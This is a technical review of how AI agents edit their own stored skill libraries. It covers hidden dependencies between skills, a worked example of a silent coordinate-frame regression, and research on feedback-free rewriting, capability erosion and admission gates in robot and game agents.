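# Revision, versioning and regression when AI agents rewrite their own stored skills

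## How stored skills come to depend on one another, and what a review approves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, calling online services, editing files or moving a robot arm. Many agents save procedures that worked, called skills, in a skill library and reuse them instead of working out the same steps again. Of the 124 papers on changing skill libraries that Li surveyed in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), 103 date from the first five months of 2026.

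In many skill libraries, the agent writes the skills and rewrites them when something goes wrong. Skills build on one another, so editing one can change what others do after they have been approved. Programmers have managed this problem for decades with version control, dependency records, and tests that they rerun after each change. It is less clear how well these methods work for a library that an agent edits on its own, partly because many skills are prose that a language model has to interpret.

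### What a skill is, and what an agent does with it

Li finds at least six structurally different things under the word "skill". For questions of revision, three forms matter most.

A code skill is a named function, often in Python, that the agent can call again. People can read it, edit it line by line and test it.

A folder skill is built around a text file named SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the public format, requires this file to contain a name, a description and, below them, instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this sort of skill as a combination of a root document, auxiliary resources and the conditions under which the skill applies. They add that once the resources include executable code, versioning, testing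 and dependency management become ongoing work.

A trained controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. It has no text for a reviewer to read. Editing it means training it further or replacing it, and the only way to find out what changed is to run it.

The same function can be a tool in one system and a skill in another. Li distinguishes the two by who maintains them. Someone outside supplies a tool, and the agent only decides when to call it, whereas the agent proposes, revises and maintains a skill as part of its own learning.

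An agent loads a folder skill in stages. At startup it loads only the name and description of every skill, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full instructions and opens scripts and reference files as needed. The description therefore both documents the skill and determines when the agent uses it.

Edits can be very small. In *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026), the agent repairs a skill by submitting a list of single-line insertions and deletions, and a delete command removes both the prose and the program. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), Yi, Qian and colleagues ran four systems that propose changes to skill libraries and counted the proposals. Most of the proposals (71%) were edits to existing skills, while 18% were new skills, 7% were merges of two skills and 4% were deletions.

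Li writes the step from one state of a library to the next as

Lₜ₊₁ = Apply(uₜ, Lₜ)

where Lₜ is the library at time t, meaning all its skills plus records about them such as usage counts and call graphs. The term uₜ is the set of edits that the agent chose after some trigger (a failed task, say) and in the light of some signal (a reward, a written critique). Between proposal and library stands an admission gate, the check that decides whether an edit gets in. It may be a unit test, a trial run or the verdict of another model. If the candidate fails, the old version stays.

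The term uₜ lists only the skills whose records the agent changed, but those changes can alter the behaviour of a much larger set of skills.

### How one skill comes to rely on another

The simplest link is a direct call, in which one skill runs another by name and uses the result. Such links accumulate quickly. In *ReSkill* (2026), where an agent revises robot programs, 39% of the functions in tasks added later directly reuse existing functions.

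Two skills may also use the same helper without either calling the other. For example, both might use a small function that removes duplicate passages from search results. When an agent changes that function to suit one skill, the change applies to every skill that uses it.

Retrieval creates dependencies between skills that are not visible in their code. The agent picks skills by their descriptions, so skills with overlapping descriptions compete for the same requests. Yi and colleagues describe how some requests go to a weaker neighbour when an edit narrows one skill's trigger. The neighbour itself has not changed, and its text may not mention the skill that used to handle those requests.

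Stored data can also tie skills together. If one skill saves records and another reads them, a change in the record format affects the second skill the next time it runs. A tool that several skills call can link them in much the same way. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) gives the example of a payment service that renames an argument and also changes the unit it expects for amounts. A skill that still uses the old argument name will probably stop with an error. A skill that uses the new name but still sends amounts in the old unit may run without an error and, if the change was from dollars to cents, charge a hundredth of the right amount.

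Robot skills can also depend on one another physically, because each step starts from the state the previous one left. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) chains four trained controllers, Reach, Grasp, Lift and Place, to stack cubes. Place was trained on the states in which successful lifts ended, so its dependence on Lift is in the training data and not in a function call. A retrained Lift could still lift perfectly but hold the cube at a slightly different angle, leaving Place to start from a state it never encountered in training. Failures in such a chain are also hard to assign. With the other three controllers frozen, 63 of the 128 failed stacking attempts went wrong only after a successful lift, but that count alone does not show whether the fault lay in the placing or in the state the lift left behind.

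*SkillOps* (2026) defines dependency in a way that covers both calls and hand-offs: skill B depends on skill A if what A produces can satisfy part of B's precondition, the condition that must hold before B may run. This definition presupposes that somebody wrote the preconditions down, which is rare in public skills. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million skill files from GitHub and found that about 9% directly rely on another skill and 37% rely on some skill, software package or outside service. Only 1.4% have a field for declaring this, such as "dependencies" or "requires". The SKILL.md format has an optional field for the system packages and network access a skill needs, but none for the other skills it relies on, and a version number fits only into a free-form metadata block. The figures come from public skills by many kinds of authors, so they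 describe the common format more than they describe agents' private libraries. Skills that an agent writes in this format still have the same gaps.

### One edit to `grasp`

Suppose a robot's library holds three code skills. The first, `grasp`, closes the gripper on an object and returns the point where the fingers took hold. The other two call it:

```python
def place_in_bin(item):
    grasp(item)
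    move_gripper(ABOVE_BIN)
    release()

def stack(block, spot):       # spot: where the block's centre should end up
    start = centre(block)     # measured in the room's coordinates
    grip = grasp(block)       # taken to be in the room's coordinates too
    move_gripper(spot + (grip - start))
    release()
```

A block's centre is at (40, 10, 2), measured in centimetres from a fixed point in the room, and the fingers close 1 cm above the centre. `grasp` returns (40, 10, 3). `stack` subtracts the centre to get (0, 0, 1), so it sends the gripper to 1 cm above the chosen spot, and the block comes down in the right place.

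Later the robot fails to pick up a ruler, and the agent rewrites `grasp` for thin objects. A ruler's edges are easiest to describe relative to the ruler, so the new version calculates in the object's frame of reference, which has its origin at the object's centre, and returns its answer in that frame too. For the same block, held in the same way and lying parallel to the room's axes, `grasp` now returns (0, 0, 1). `stack` still subtracts (40, 10, 2), gets (−40, −10, −1), and releases the block about 41 cm to the side of the intended spot.

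The edit passes the test of `grasp`, which checks whether the gripper holds the object. `place_in_bin` still works because it ignores the value that `grasp` returns. `stack` produces no error message because it still receives three numbers. This is a silent change, one that shows neither in the skill's own text nor in an error message. Even a test of `stack` could miss it, because how far off the block lands depends on where it started. If the tester always put the block close to the room's fixed point, it would land nearly right.

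Li distinguishes a refinement, which leaves a skill's interface unchanged, from a rewrite, which may change it. The new `grasp` is a refinement if judged by its signature, because it has the same name, takes the same argument and returns the same kind of value. But the interface that `stack` relied on also included the meaning of the returned numbers, which the code recorded only in a comment.

`stack` gets the new `grasp` because its text contains only the name `grasp`, which Python looks up when `stack` runs. Python's *Execution model* gives this rule for any name that a function uses but does not define. The manual's example sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, sets `i` to 42 and then calls the function, which prints 42. The rule also explains why deleting a skill can be safer than editing it. If the agent had deleted `grasp`, the lookup would have failed and Python would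 have stopped with an error that names the missing function.

Hosted folder skills follow a similar rule at a larger scale. Anthropic's *Using Agent Skills with the API* warns that a request that doesn't specify a version gets the newest one, so when anyone in the same workspace uploads a new version, it immediately changes what agents in production run. OpenAI's *Skills* lists a request that changes a skill's default version.

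This is an ordinary mistake. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) presents a checker that infers which frame each variable in a robot program belongs to. It reported 190 inconsistencies across 180 public projects, and 154 of them were real. Human programmers wrote that code, but agents have trouble with coordinate conventions too. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a language model rewrote a robot's controller between trials, and one fault it had to diagnose was a coordinate with the wrong sign for the camera convention. A checker like PhysFrame might well catch the `grasp` edit if it reads `stack` together with `grasp`, but it would find no inconsistency in the edited function alone.

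Common robot benchmarks would not be much help in checking whether a changed skill breaks a task that used to work. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that several well-known ones test new tasks while keeping the set of skills fixed.

### What the approval of `stack` was worth

Suppose a reviewer approved `stack` before the edit to `grasp`. An approval is a recorded judgement, by a person or a program, that agents may use a given version of a skill. It means that the skill's text, run with specific dependencies, behaved acceptably in specific checks. The edit doesn't change the text of `stack`, and the record of those checks is still accurate. But `stack` now runs with a different version of `grasp` from the one used in the checks, so they are no longer evidence of how `stack` behaves.

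The approval of `place_in_bin` lapses for the same reason, although that skill works as well as before. A lapsed approval means only that nobody has checked the current combination. Careful auditing therefore takes a lot of work, and most of the rechecking may find no problems.

Software engineers have two standard ways to track such changes, version numbers and content hashes. A version number is a label that the maintainer changes with each release. A content hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's bytes, so that two different files practically never share one. In the example, the edit changes neither one for `stack`, so an approval tied to a hash of `stack` alone would still stand. Names are even less reliable identifiers. Jia and colleagues found that 59% of public skills share their name with at least one other, almost always one with different contents.

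A pin is a dependent skill's fixed reference to one exact version of another skill, rather than to the latest version. If `stack` had pinned the old `grasp`, it would have kept working and its approval would have remained valid. However, `stack` would not have gained the ability to pick up rulers, and the library would have two versions of `grasp` to maintain. Anthropic recommends pinning for production use, but there an application sets the pin in its request to choose which version of each skill the agent gets. This does not let one skill pin another. Pinning a skill's text also does not fix the contents of a shared data store or the angle at which a cube arrives.

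Finding out which approvals an edit puts in doubt requires a dependency graph, which uses arrows to show which items rely on which. *Agent Skills Under Change* draws each arrow from an item to one that relies on it, so the arrows lead from an edited item to whatever then needs checking. The edited item and everything that relies on it, directly or through others, form the dependency closure. For `grasp`, the closure is all three skills. Jia and colleagues describe a much larger case, a suite of 140 skills about safeguarding Bitcoin that refer to one another in circles, so an edit to one may mean checking them all. A graph built from function calls alone would omit every link that runs through descriptions, stored data or the physical world.

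Once the closure is known, the remaining work is to rerun tests. A regression is the loss of working behaviour after a change, and a regression test is a check that passed before the change and is rerun afterwards to catch such a loss. The useful test here would have `stack` place a block from several starting positions and measure where it lands.

For ordinary code, such a test can often compare the new output with a stored one. A skill that a language model carries out has no fixed output to compare, because the model may word its answer differently or call its tools in another order on each run and still be right. Yi and colleagues describe this as the lack of a fixed oracle, a reference for the correct result. The test therefore has to check a property that every acceptable run shares, either in the answer or in the steps that led to it. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving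 Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) uses a trace check, which examines the steps, to test whether the agent read the database back before it allocated anything. Its tests fill in names and numbers from live data when they run, so the same test can serve later versions of the skill. They also rerun when the underlying model or a tool changes, because the skill depends on these too and the library's owner often can't control when they change.

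A review can also approve a worse skill by chance. If an edit cuts a skill's success rate from 95% to 80%, five independent reruns will still all succeed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Five passes in a row give the reviewer some information, but they don't show that the edit preserved the old behaviour.

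## Thirty rounds of rewriting with no feedback

Some agents change their skills with no admission gate. By default, Nous Research's Hermes Agent edits its skills without testing the changes, as Guo, Chen and colleagues note in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026). Often no test is available, because someone wants a skill shortened or adapted to another project but has no task with a known right answer to try the result on.

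Guo and colleagues tested rewriting without feedback, starting from skills that experts had written. They gave a model the text of a skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and told it to identify problems and improve the skill. The model got no task to try, no results and no evaluation of its work. Each rewrite became the input for the next, for thirty rounds. The same model then worked as an agent with the rewritten skills, so that any adaptation to its own habits could improve its performance.

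The six models were GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Flash from Alibaba, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro from Xiaomi. The main test was SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks from eight domains, including finance and software engineering. For each task, an agent works through many steps, and a program checks the final state of its files. In the two simpler tests, the model reads the skill once and answers a question. LogicBench has 760 logical reasoning questions, and MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 questions that ask for a medical calculation from a patient's notes.

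### How much the skills lost

On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7% after thirty rounds. Nearly half of the drop (7.1 points) came with the first rewrite, and the loss had reached 10.9 points by the fifth. After thirty rounds, every model did worse on every benchmark than it had with the original skills. The one clear early exception was MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which gained 2.3 points on SkillsBench from its first rewrite, or two tasks out of 87.

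After thirty rewrites, models using the skills did no better on LogicBench than models with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench they did slightly worse, with 78.7% of answers correct against 81.1% for models with no skill.

In the main experiment, each agent attempted each SkillsBench task once, so luck affects the figures for single models. GPT-5.6-Luna had the largest loss, 23.0 points. When Guo and colleagues ran it at least sixteen times per task with each version, the loss was about 13 points, and the rewritten skills scored lower in all sixteen full evaluations. In a separate batch of runs, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol lost only 5.8 and 6.9 points with their own round-thirty skills. The evidence that the rewritten skills perform worse therefore looks solid, but the size of the loss is less certain.

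Retrying did not make up for the loss. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skill but never in sixteen attempts with the rewritten one. The reverse happened on two tasks.

### Which knowledge goes first

Without feedback, a model can draw only on the current skill and on its prior, which is Guo and colleagues' term for what the model already tends to write about the topic. To sample the prior, they had each model write ten skills from the one-sentence topic alone, without seeing the expert's text.

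They first compared whole documents, using a measure of word overlap that gives extra weight to distinctive terms such as commands and file paths. On their scale, 1 is the typical distance between two skills that the model wrote itself. The experts' skills started at an average distance of 1.37 from the self-written ones. After five rounds they were at 1.19, and after thirty at 1.22. The rewritten skills had moved towards what the model would have written anyway and then stopped. The pass rate kept falling, so overall similarity evidently didn't fully explain the decline.

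The researchers split the experts' skills into items, such as a list entry, a paragraph or a block of code. The SkillsBench skills yielded 6,605 items. For each item, a judge model counted how many of the ten self-written skills stated the same content and decided whether the rewritten skill still carried the item's full meaning. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten self-written skills survived thirty rounds of rewriting, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none.

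Items of the latter kind also rarely came back. On SkillsBench, 6% of those that a model lost in its first rewrite were present again after round thirty, compared with 30% of the other lost items.

These counts depend on the judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, which was also one of the models studied. Guo and colleagues tested the judge on cases with known answers. When they gave it the unchanged original as the rewrite, it marked no items as lost. When they gave it the skill for a different task, it marked only 1.3% of items as kept. Two other models judged a sample of 20 tasks and found a similar gap.

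The researchers tested whether the missing items caused the decline by putting them back. They removed any passage in the round-thirty skills that contained a weakened or altered version of a lost item, then restored the expert's wording. They made three versions of each skill. The first restored only the lost items outside the prior (those that none of the ten self-written skills stated), the second restored only the other lost items, and the third restored all the lost items. The table gives average pass rates in percent.

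| Benchmark | Original | Round 30 | Items outside the prior restored | Other lost items restored | All lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 34.5 | 30.1 | 35.8 |
| LogicBench | 86.2 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as many as restoring the others. The comparison is a little uneven because rewriting had removed more items outside the prior. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the published percentages imply that it removed roughly 2,500 of them, against 1,600 of the others.

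A second experiment avoids that difficulty. Guo and colleagues deleted equal numbers of words from the original skills, a little under a quarter of the text, and ran the two OpenAI models. Deleting items outside the prior lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6. The gap between the two deletions is only two tasks for GPT-6.1-Sol, so this is supporting evidence at best, but it agrees with the restoration results.

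The models also tend to leave out the same things. On average, 82% of the SkillsBench items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with the 48% expected if the sets were unrelated. A second model that reviews a rewrite from general knowledge would therefore probably miss many of the same omissions. Comparing the rewrite with a saved copy of the old text would reveal them.

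The amount of text lost poorly predicts how much performance drops. Guo and colleagues repeated the procedure on two written policies, which set the rules for customer-service agents at an airline and a shop. GPT-6.1-Sol kept 66% of the items outside its prior, far more than in the SkillsBench skills, but its pass rate still fell from 72.6% to 18.9%.

All these figures concern the document that the model edited. Each SkillsBench task came with a single skill, chosen in advance, and the scripts in the skill's folder did not change. Guo and colleagues did not study skills that work together, so their results do not show how much of the loss would reach skills that depend on the edited one. Some of it could, because a model writing from the topic alone might leave out a convention between two skills, such as the room coordinates that `stack` expected from `grasp`.

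### Marking the text instead of rewriting it

Guo and colleagues turned their finding into a method called SkillDiff, which leaves the expert's wording unchanged. The model writes ten skills from the topic, and the judge finds the items in the expert's skill that none of the ten contains. SkillDiff then puts a bold tag before each of these items and adds a note at the top, an instruction for the agent to carry the tagged procedures, parameters and exceptions into its plan as written. Skills get 31 tags on average. Deleting the tags and the note restores the original file byte for byte.

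With the marked skills, the average pass rate on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points over the originals, and all six models improved. Four of the six gains were only 1.1 to 3.4 points, or one to three tasks. Individual gains that small could be chance, since GPT-5.6-Luna's score with unchanged skills had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across full evaluations. Chance is a less likely explanation for all six models improving. If the effect is real, part of the problem with expert skills is that agents read the unusual instructions but still follow their usual approach.

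### Whether feedback cures the loss

An agent that learns from its work normally has at least its own judgement of how a task went, but that may not be enough feedback. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds on office tasks such as filling in court forms. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply when the agent criticised its own attempts, but it kept rising through the fourth round when the agent could ask questions of a teacher with access to human-written skills.

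The teacher supplied knowledge from outside the model, which would explain the difference if Guo and colleagues are right about what gets lost. But the advantage did not appear in the main comparison, which used six models, 20 tasks and fewer rounds. There, skills revised with a teacher's help reached 27.5% accuracy, while self-revised skills reached 31.1%.

Feedback from real test scores can also mislead if the tests are narrow. In *SkillEvoReg*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed the SkillOpt system as it revised a spreadsheet skill over eight passes. Between the fourth and eighth passes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 61.7% on workbooks of a familiar kind but fell from 46.7% to 37.5% on workbooks with more varied structure, while the skill grew to 23.6 times its initial length. This is a single run of one system, but an admission gate that tested only familiar workbooks would have scored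 the later skill higher.

### When a full library moves to a new subject

A library can also lose old abilities without anyone rewriting the skills behind them. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a 30-entry skill bank and mathematics problems in algebra, then geometry, then number theory. A model wrote new skills after failures. Once the bank was full, each new skill replaced the least-used one. The geometry stage included no algebra problems, so algebra skills went unused and became the first candidates for removal.

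Yu and colleagues call the resulting loss capability erosion. Erosion in this sense is the drop in success on old tasks after an update, in percentage points. Their remedy, Capability-Preserving Evolution (CPE), adds a penalty for change. In place of the library R that does best on the new tasks, the agent looks for the one that minimises

E(R) + λ · D(R, R₀)

where E(R) is the error on new tasks, R₀ is the current library, and D measures how far R departs from the structures that earlier tasks relied on. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and with λ = 0 only the new tasks count.

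They also give a mathematical argument for why the direction of an edit matters as well as its size. Suppose that continuous numbers describe the agent's state and that this state is already the best one nearby for the old tasks. A small step of size η along the direction g, which reduces error on the new tasks fastest, then raises error on the old ones by about

½ η² gᵀHg

where the matrix H describes how steeply the old tasks' error climbs in each direction. If the old tasks are insensitive to a change in direction g, this term is zero. If they are sensitive to it, even a small step does harm. The argument fits the weights of a neural network well. Skills written in prose have no such smooth coordinates, so for a skill library it is an analogy.

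In the skill experiments, CPE was a set of rules for managing the bank. It checked new skills against a record of abilities to preserve, merged related skills to free space, and kept skills with a good history from being deleted.

After all three stages, agents with CPE scored only 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than agents without it, across two models and three subjects. In algebra, which the agents learned first, GPT-5 nano reached 85.9% with CPE and 84.3% without. With at most 1,000 test problems per subject, a difference of about that size could be due to chance. Geometry improved by less than half a point. The largest gains were in number theory, which the agents learned last and had no later stage in which to forget, so better retention can't fully explain the benefit.

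A general penalty on change can also reduce accuracy on new tasks. In a later comparison by Yi and colleagues, the stronger of two CPE settings cut erosion from 18.7 to 7.9 points but lowered new-task accuracy from 62.4% to 49.1%, a much larger drop than with tests kept with each skill.

Yu and colleagues measured success by subject, so a lower algebra score could mean that the agent had lost a useful skill or that it now retrieved a less suitable one. They did not trace links between skills, so their results do not show whether removing one skill broke another that relied on it.

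### Edits that each fix a real failure

A skill file can deteriorate even when every edit has passed a test. In *SKILL-KD*, Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026) used a strong model as a teacher for a weaker one, the student. When the student failed a task, the teacher tried the same task, and an editing agent compared the two attempts and proposed a change to the student's skill file. The student then retried the task, and the change entered the file only if the student succeeded. This admission gate tested each change only on the task that had prompted it.

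From the edit histories, Shi and colleagues describe three ways in which such a file drifts:

- Case-specific drift: each edit moves a rule's boundary towards the latest example. A rule on whether to include units in an answer changed back and forth in this way.
- Skill bloat: correct but narrow repairs pile up, some of them tied to particular spreadsheet cells.
- Destructive update: an edit overwrites something useful that an earlier edit had added.

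Their example of a destructive update comes from spreadsheet tasks. One rule contained a working method for tiered bonuses, where different slices of income earn different rates. It explained how to convert currency text into numbers and calculate the amount within each tier. Later the student failed a conditional sum because it wrote pseudo-code instead of a program that runs. The editing agent then made the same rule more general, telling the student to write executable code. This fixed the conditional sum but weakened the bonus instructions, and there was no test of the bonus calculation to block the change.

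Their remedy is a detailed version history. For every edit, the log stores the rule before and after, the reason for the change, and a link to the attempts that led to it. The editing agent can open those attempts before it changes the rule again. In the bonus case, this let the agent store the advice about executable code separately and leave the calculation intact.

With access to the history, the student averaged 66.8% over five benchmarks, against 58.7% without it, and the final skill files held 38 rules instead of 85. The shorter files do not account for most of that gain, because about two thirds of it comes from LiveMath, a set of 124 mathematics questions, where the two files had nearly the same number of rules (four and five). Each score comes from a single evaluation run. Shi and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of drift contributed. They also did not measure whether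 changing one rule altered how the student applied the others, although the student read the whole file for every task.

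## Robot code libraries that add skills and robot code libraries that rewrite them

The skill files in the previous section mostly stood alone, but in a robot's code library, later functions call earlier ones, as `stack` calls `grasp`. Two early systems handled changes to such a library differently. Voyager (2023) plays the video game Minecraft and saves a function each time it completes a task. It can also replace a function that other skills already call. Lifelong Robot Library Learning, or LRLL (2024), controls a robot arm and regularly reorganises the programs it has collected.

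### What Voyager does with a name it has used before

Robotics took the idea of a skill library from a game, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for the physical world. In the game agent from *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 picks a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a JavaScript function to carry it out. The function runs in the game, and GPT-4 gets up to four rounds to repair it. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, checks the agent's inventory and surroundings and judges whether the task is done. If so, the function enters the library.

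For each new task, Voyager finds the five stored skills whose descriptions fit best and puts their code into GPT-4's prompt, along with a note that the function GPT-4 writes "will be reused for building more complex functions". The library helped most with the hardest goals. The agent made iron tools in all three runs with or without the library, but it made diamond tools only with the library, in one run of three.

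Voyager's critic decides which functions enter the skill library, and removing it cut the number of different items the agent discovered by 73%. The critic does make mistakes, and in one case it failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. This kind of mistake keeps a good function out of the library. The critic could also let in a bad function by wrongly judging that a task had succeeded.

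Voyager adds new skills to its library and can also overwrite existing ones. *Voyager*, a 2026 review of the released code from the Commonplace knowledge-base project, reports that a new program with the name of an existing skill replaces the live entry. Versioned copies of the files stay on disk, but the agent no longer uses the old ones. The library is therefore not append-only, although Wang and colleagues describe it as ever-growing and Li and colleagues note that Voyager has no step that prunes or retires skills.

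Skills that call the function then get the new version. When the agent acts, Voyager joins the code of all its live skills and passes it to the game with the newly written program. Only one function in that code has the name, so every caller runs it. This is an inference from the review's account of the code, which makes any other outcome unlikely, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. The same late lookup sent the block to the wrong place after the edit to `grasp`.

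Before Voyager overwrites a function, its critic judges the new version only on the task that prompted it. Voyager does not rerun the function's callers, and it has little to rerun them with, because each skill is stored without a test, preconditions or a record of the run that led to its approval. According to an older note from the same project, also titled *Voyager*, the library does not model how skills relate to each other, so anyone looking for the callers has to search the code for the function's name.

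"Append-only" therefore fairly describes Voyager's list of names, but not the code behind them. How much this matters depends on how often GPT-4 reuses a name, which is unclear. Voyager probably reduces name clashes by showing GPT-4 the completed tasks when it chooses the next one.

### How LRLL reorganises its code

The simulated robot arm in *Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2024) started with very simple skills: moving to a position, opening and closing the gripper, and recognising objects. It then went through four learning cycles of increasing difficulty, ending with long rearrangements of blocks and bowls.

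LRLL keeps functions in a library and worked examples in a separate memory. Each example consists of an instruction, the program that carried it out and a second program that checks the result against the simulator's exact state. For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a fresh program after reading similar examples. A cycle goes as follows:

1. A human teacher provides a few demonstrations and some hints.
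2. The model proposes variations and combinations of the demonstrated tasks and tries them in the simulator. Successful attempts go into the memory and into a replay buffer, which also saves the starting state of each task.
3. LRLL groups programs that have the same structure apart from names and constants. The model turns each group into one or more general functions.
4. The model rewrites the teacher's demonstrations so that they call the new functions.
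5. The agent attempts the cycle's tasks again, starting with only the rewritten demonstrations as examples.
6. If a task that succeeded earlier now fails, LRLL rewrites its old program with the new functions and puts it back in the memory as an extra example.

The first two steps are the "wake" phase and the rest are the "sleep" phase. In symbols, the library update in step 3 is

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ ∪ {new functions}

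so the rewriting applies to the worked examples, and the existing functions stay as they are. Li and colleagues accordingly say that LRLL only appends skills to its library. The formula does leave open what happens when the model picks a name that is already taken. In Python, a second definition of a name in the same file replaces the first, and LRLL would then behave like Voyager.

Changes are easier to audit in LRLL than in Voyager. Voyager changes a function without changing the text of the programs that call it. LRLL leaves the old function alone and edits the programs that should use the new one, so each change is visible in the text of the program it affects.

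The replay reruns tasks that worked before, and Li and colleagues call it an early form of regression testing. When a task fails, LRLL adds an example instead of rejecting the new function or going back to the old library. This makes sense if the model hadn't worked out how to use the new function. But if the function is faulty, the rewritten example may well call it too, and the published procedure doesn't run the example before storing it.

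LRLL also empties the replay buffer at the start of each cycle, so it never tests a new function on practice tasks from earlier cycles.

### What the 88.1% and 93.5% measure

Tziafas and Kasaei tested LRLL on two further sets of tasks. The forward-transfer tasks are unseen combinations of the current cycle's tasks with earlier ones, and LRLL's reported average on them is 88.1%. The four published rates average about 86%, so the 88.1% may be an error. The backward-transfer tasks repeat the previous cycle's forward-transfer tasks, and LRLL's average on them is 93.5%.

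The table rearranges their results so that each row follows one set of tasks. It gives success rates in percent for LRLL and for a version without the sleep phase.

| Tasks from the cycle on | LRLL, same cycle | LRLL, one cycle later | No sleep phase, same cycle | No sleep phase, one cycle later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial coordination | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Visual reasoning | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
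| Object manipulation | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Rearrangement | 70.2 | not tested | 64.0 | not tested |

The backward average is higher even though nothing improved between the two tests. This is because it leaves out rearrangement, the hardest set, and includes a second score of 100% for the first cycle, which had no earlier tasks to return to.

Nothing got worse either, which is evidence against large regressions. Tziafas and Kasaei take this as a sign that a model that learns from examples in its prompt is immune to forgetting. However, the version without the sleep phase was just as stable, so neither the refactoring nor the replay explains the stability. The sleep phase did improve performance on new combinations, especially in object manipulation, and cut the storage needed for the examples to about an eighth.

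The test is also limited as a check for regressions because it goes back only one cycle, and its average could stay the same even if one task was lost and another gained. It also can't show whether overwriting a function is safe, since LRLL's update rule only adds functions.

### Stricter gates in 2026

Newer systems require more evidence before a skill enters the library. *Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between three language-model agents. The Proposer writes robot programs and suggests updates. The Verifier has access to the simulator's exact state and explains what went wrong. The Governor decides whether an update enters the library, based on 25 trial runs from starting conditions not used in training. It considers successes, failures and any regressions from the library before the update.

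These runs use the whole updated library, so they can reveal damage to a skill that relies on the edited one, but only if a run uses the dependent skill. The 25 runs can't cover all 90 tasks in one of the training sets, and so few runs can also easily miss a modest loss.

Skill2Real protects against regression mainly through the order in which it learns. It first spends three rounds on local skills such as grasping and placing, then freezes them and spends four rounds on task-level skills that combine them. Because the local skills are frozen, task-level skills never need retesting after a change to a local skill. But some faults in a local skill may only show up in a long task, when the skill is already frozen and the system can only work around them.

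Li and colleagues report that success on unseen long tasks fell from 56.3% to 43.0% when He and colleagues removed the Governor. The version without the Governor had the same number of training runs but no validation runs, so the full system also used more simulation. Still, the 13-point difference suggests that the Governor keeps out updates that do real harm.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a fresh agent reproduce each repair. One coding agent works on a task until its program succeeds, then proposes a lesson for the library. A verifier agent that took no part in the work receives the lesson and tries the same task from some of the starting conditions. The lesson enters the library only if the verifier also succeeds and the code uses only permitted functions. This guards against lessons that worked by luck or that only the original agent could apply. It gives less evidence that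 a lesson will help with other tasks, because the verifier repeats the task that produced it.

ASPIRE stores skills as advice, with each entry describing a type of failure, what to do about it and when that remedy applies, sometimes with a short piece of code. Agents read the relevant entries and write their own programs, so changes to the library don't break finished programs. Later programs do depend on the library's contents, and ASPIRE does not routinely retest them. Once all tasks are finished, it allows one rerun of low-scoring tasks that used an earlier version of the library. Li and colleagues describe one such rerun in which four of five tasks improved. ASPIRE does not rerun tasks that already scored well, so this step is unlikely to detect regressions.

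RATs, short for Robotics Agent Teams, comes closest to having the records that a retest would need. In this system, which Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, agents set themselves practice tasks in simulation and save useful functions from the programs that work. Each skill's record lists the other skills it depends on, its preconditions and how often it has succeeded. The record also places the skill in one of three tiers:

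- A new skill starts as *experimental*.
- It becomes *verified* after at least three uses with a success rate of 50% or more.
- It becomes *deprecated* after at least ten uses with a success rate of 20% or less, and the planner no longer sees it by default.

Verified skills can also lose their status after sustained poor performance, but this may take a while. A snapshot of the library after 15 rounds of practice contains three verified skills, with success rates of 25%, 42% and 43%. All three had evidently met the 50% mark at some point and then dropped below it without losing the label, so "verified" often doesn't mean that a skill currently works. If the deprecation rule counts all past uses, a skill that succeeded ten times in a row would have to fail 40 times in a row before it qualified for deprecation.

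Every five rounds, a curator agent in RATs merges or rewrites nearly identical skill functions. The system uses recorded dependencies to load the right code when a skill runs. These dependencies would also be enough to find every skill that calls a rewritten one, but Zhang and colleagues describe no step that retests those callers. If a rewrite breaks a caller, the damage shows up later as failed tasks and a slowly falling success rate.

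### Whether a library should ever overwrite a skill

One reason never to overwrite a function is that old callers keep the code they were approved with, as they would by pinning a version. If the agent in the earlier example had saved its new function as `grasp_thin` and left `grasp` alone, only the new function would have needed a test.

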